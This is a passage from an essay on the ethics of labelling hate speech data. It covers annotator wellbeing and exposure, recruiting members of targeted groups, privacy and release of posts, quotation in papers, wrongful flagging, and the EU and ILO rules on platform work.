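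Nine papers discussed the wellbeing of annotators, participants or researchers. The protections included letting annotators leave at any time, offering mental health support, and holding briefings and regular check-ins. Eight discussed how the team recruited or paid people. Other teams can't copy such measures from papers that don't report them.

### Which protections have researchers tested?

Image blurring is one of the few protections supported by an experiment. Das, Dang and Lease (2020) concluded that interactive blurring, which lets moderators reveal an image when they need to, reduced their exposure to harmful images while keeping the work fast and accurate.

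Kirk and colleagues suggest that teams could mask harmful words in a similar way, but warn that this may interfere with annotation. If the slur were hidden in the post by the woman who repeats it to report abuse, an annotator could probably still tell that she was reporting abuse. Masking might even discourage annotators from labelling by keyword. But an annotator who can't see the slur may not know which group it targets, and the bus reply contains no word to mask. A program that masks words would also need a lexicon, which would have all the faults of a slur list. A team could test masking by showing the same posts masked to half its annotators and unmasked to the rest, then comparing both labels and distress.

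Kirk and colleagues also recommend active learning to limit annotators' exposure, but Hakimi and colleagues' TikTok experiment suggests that it doesn't reliably reduce the amount of labelling.

Spreading the work over more people may reduce total distress, though the evidence is indirect. Suppose a dataset has 20,000 posts, 30% of them hateful, and three people must read each post. A team of three would read 6,000 hateful posts each, and a team of 30 would read 600 each. The total exposure is the same, but Spence and DeMarco found much more distress among moderators who saw distressing content daily than among those who saw it weekly or monthly. If exposure causes the difference, the larger team should suffer less in total, but it would cost more to train.

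Support for briefings, check-ins, debriefings and counselling comes mostly from recommendations rather than trials. The one long study of a support programme for moderators had no comparison group. Shmueli and colleagues mention that the Linguistic Data Consortium, which builds language datasets, was already arranging stress-relieving activities around 2000, after people annotating broadcast news reported nightmares. Most of these measures are inexpensive, so they are worth providing even without trials. But because their benefits are uncertain, offering a counselling hotline does not justify assigning annotators more hateful posts.

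### Who should read attacks on a group?

Kirk and colleagues agree with scholars who argue that people who receive abuse should define what counts as harm, because privileged outsiders are badly placed to recognise it. Belonging to a targeted group does change some labels, though on average less than this argument suggests. These people may also find the posts most painful to read. The Belmont principle of justice counts against both relying on members of a minority and excluding them. Relying on them puts the unpleasant work on people who already face the abuse, while excluding them denies them paid work and a say in the labels.

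Exposure depends heavily on how the team divides the posts. Suppose a dataset has 1,500 posts about the minority. Of these, 200 are open attacks that everyone recognises. Another 100 use the invented coded insult from earlier, which members of the minority call hateful with a probability of 0.9 and outsiders with a probability of 0.3. The other 1,200 are harmless, but each outsider wrongly flags them 5% of the time. Three people from a group read each post assigned to that group, and the majority decides the label.

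| Arrangement | Posts each member reads | Attacks among them | Coded insults labelled hateful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders label everything | 0 | 0 | 22 |
| Members label everything | 1,500 | 300 | 97 |
| Members label posts that any outsider flagged | 437 | 266 | 64 |
| Members label only posts that divide the outsiders | 234 | 63 | 64 |

Annotators from the targeted group read 71% fewer posts if they are sent only the flagged ones, but they still read nearly all the attacks, which rise from 20% to 61% of what they read. Sending them only the posts that outside annotators disagree on catches as many coded insults as sending every flagged post. It also spares them all the open attacks, which need no special knowledge to label.

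Both arrangements miss the one-third of coded insults that all three outsiders consider harmless. Members could read a random sample of the posts that the outsiders unanimously passed, to estimate how many insults were missed. In real data the groups usually disagree less, so the gain in accuracy would be smaller, but members would also have fewer disputed posts to read.

A team that needs the judgement of people from a targeted group should hire them as paid experts instead of relying on chance to include a few among its crowdworkers. They should have a say in the guidelines, so that they influence the definition of hate speech as well as the labels. A team can't predict from group membership how one person will react, so these experts should be able to turn down posts about their own group.

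A small panel of trained experts is easier to look after than a crowd. The team knows how many hateful posts each person has read, can pay by the hour, and can notice when somebody goes quiet. Kirk and colleagues point out that such contact is harder to sustain with crowd workers hired through another company. Wang and colleagues add that small, hand-picked panels suit prescriptive annotation and that crowds are better for descriptive annotation. The drawback of a small panel is that the same few people read all the posts.

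Annotators on small panels also have less privacy. Suppose a team publishes every annotator's votes, as users of the data would like, together with gender in two categories, region in two, political leaning in three and age in five. If each of the 60 possible combinations were equally common, an annotator on a panel of 12 would have an 83% chance of being the only one with their combination, and a colleague could then look up how they voted on any post. In a crowd of 641, almost nobody would have a unique combination.

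Protecting annotators' identities matters more for hate speech than for most subjects. Kirk and colleagues describe how researchers who published a paper on online misogyny faced abuse and attacks by politicians, and had their personal information published. Dataset builders should therefore give annotators new random codes, keep names and worker codes out of the release, and describe small panels only in broad categories. They should also explain this to annotators before they agree to take part.

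The case for less human labelling is simplest for training data. If a model can label posts about as well as people can, there is no need to expose annotators to harm, and reusing an existing dataset avoids that harm too. People still need to label the test set, and a team can use some of what it saves to protect them well.

### Privacy, deletion and release

People whose posts are labelled have even less say than the annotators. A builder who collects 50,000 posts can hardly ask everyone who wrote one for consent. Some of the writers are victims, such as a woman reporting a slur used against her, and careless labelling may mark her post as hate speech.

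Wang and colleagues found that 21 papers discussed anonymity, which builders usually protect by releasing either post identifiers alone or text without identifying details.

Sharing post identifiers instead of text gives the people who wrote the posts some control, because any post they delete drops out of the dataset, but the dataset also shrinks. When Xiao and colleagues went back to the disputed HateXplain tweets, they could find only about a fifth of them. The losses are unlikely to be random, because platforms remove some hateful posts and suspend some of the accounts behind them. The remaining posts may be milder than the original set, and two teams that download the data a year apart will test their classifiers on different posts.

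Publishing the full text of posts avoids these problems and lets other researchers recheck the labels. But removing usernames doesn't reliably hide who wrote them, because anyone can search for the exact sentence while the post is online. People who delete a post they regret also can't delete the copies in other people's datasets.

A reasonable compromise is to treat training and test data differently. A large training set can lose some posts without much damage, so releasing only post identifiers is usually enough. A test set has to stay the same for results to be comparable, and it contains posts from far fewer people. Its builders could share the text only with researchers who sign an agreement, and remove a post if its author asks. Such agreements depend on trust, since builders can't easily check whether a recipient deleted anything.

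Releasing a dataset also creates a risk of misuse. Somebody could use it to train a program that writes abuse, to find wording that classifiers miss, or to track down the people in it. Eleven of the surveyed papers considered misuse, and typically concluded that the benefits outweighed the harm. Four teams withheld their data because of the risk, and three others set conditions on its use. Withholding the data makes misuse harder, but also stops outsiders from finding bad labels. Anyone who only wants examples of hate can find plenty online, so the strongest reason for restricting a dataset is usually to protect the people in it.

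### Quotation and wrongful flagging

Researchers also expose people when they quote posts in papers. Kirk and colleagues recommend warning readers at least a page before any example, making clear that the words are not the researchers' own, removing identifying details, and replacing slurs and group names with placeholders. They acknowledge research suggesting that warnings can reinforce harm, but think the benefits probably outweigh this.

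Placeholders work well for a sentence built around a slur, but not for a coded insult, because readers need the exact wording to recognise the insult. Readers also need to see some difficult cases to judge an annotation scheme. Paraphrasing a post keeps its meaning and makes its author harder to find, but loses some precision.

Kirk and colleagues also worry about how a dataset as a whole portrays a group. If a group is mentioned rarely, and then mostly in abuse, the dataset shows its members mainly as targets. Dataset builders therefore owe counterexamples, such as Yoder and colleagues' anti-racist texts, to the people in the data as well as to the classifier's users.

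Wrongful flagging affects people whose posts were never in the dataset. Sap and colleagues' classifier, for example, tended to rate tweets in African American English as more offensive. Dataset builders can't apologise to each person affected, but they can measure false positives separately for each group and dialect, publish the results, and state what the labels shouldn't be used for.

### Which annotators do the new labour laws cover?

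The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), the Platform Work Directive, covers people who work through digital platforms inside the EU, including online. If the facts show that a platform directs and controls someone, courts must presume an employment relationship unless the platform proves otherwise. When an automated system helps to refuse payment or suspend an account, the worker is entitled to written reasons and can ask for a review, which the platform must answer within two weeks. These rights would give some protection to crowd workers who label against their own judgement for fear of losing pay. Platforms must also provide a private way for workers to talk to each other.

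The directive deals less with the content of the posts. Platforms have to assess the psychological risks of the software that assigns and monitors work, so a quota of seven seconds a post should count as a risk, but having to read a stream of slurs might not. Platforms owe this duty only to people with an employment relationship.

One article restricts how platforms can protect annotators. Platforms may not use automated monitoring to process data about a worker's emotional or psychological state, which would probably rule out watching for slowing reactions as a sign of stress, as Gauthier and colleagues suggest. They also may not use such systems to infer ethnicity, political opinions or sexual orientation, so a platform could not guess from people's past labels who belongs to a targeted group and then send them posts about it. It is better in any case to ask people and let them refuse.

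Only four EU countries wrote the directive into national law by the deadline of 2 December 2026, according to Stawiska (2026) in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, counted three (Italy, Slovakia and Estonia) and found that about half of the other 24 were debating bills. Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, points to Lithuania as the fourth. A directive binds governments first, so most annotators in the EU are still waiting for these rights.

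The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for work, adopted the *Convention concerning Decent Work in the Platform Economy* (2026) on 12 June 2026. The vote was 406 to 8 with 36 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO adopts landmark treaty on gig work* (2026). The treaty covers online workers anywhere, whether employed or self-employed, though a country may exclude limited categories after consulting employers and workers. It binds only countries that ratify it.

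The ILO's 2026 convention on platform work would give workers the right to leave a situation they reasonably believe to be an imminent and serious danger to their life or health. De Stefano (2026), who advised the workers' side in the negotiations, applies this right to online workers exposed to harmful content in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*. A platform might well reply that no single hateful tweet is an imminent danger. The convention's duty to prevent occupational disease and other injuries to health looks more useful for annotators, because it doesn't depend on an emergency and fits harm that builds up over months.

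The convention leaves a good deal unsettled, including debates over pay and employment status, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *From invisibility to protection*. Neither law covers everyone who labels hate speech:

| | EU directive | ILO convention |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd worker in Germany | Yes, once Germany passes its law | Yes, if Germany ratifies |
| Crowd worker in Kenya | No | Yes, if Kenya ratifies |
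| Student whom a university hires directly | No | No |
| Moderator at an outsourcing firm in Nairobi | No | Unclear |

It is unclear whether the convention covers moderators, because it defines a platform as a business that organises or facilitates work using automated decision-making systems. A contractor with an office, shifts and supervisors may not meet that definition, even if its client's software assigns the posts. The workers with the best evidence of harm could therefore end up relying on ordinary employment law, as the Kenyan claimants do now.

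Article 10 of the EU's AI Act sets standards for the data used to train, validate and test high-risk AI systems, including how providers annotate and label it. The data has to be relevant, representative and as free of errors as possible, and providers have to look for biases that could lead to discrimination, which should include the kind that Sap and colleagues found. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes certain systems for hiring, policing and border control, but not ordinary content moderation, so a social network's hate speech classifier would normally fall outside the article. The article gives annotators no right to pay, breaks or support, and a provider could meet its standards with accurate labels made by badly treated people.
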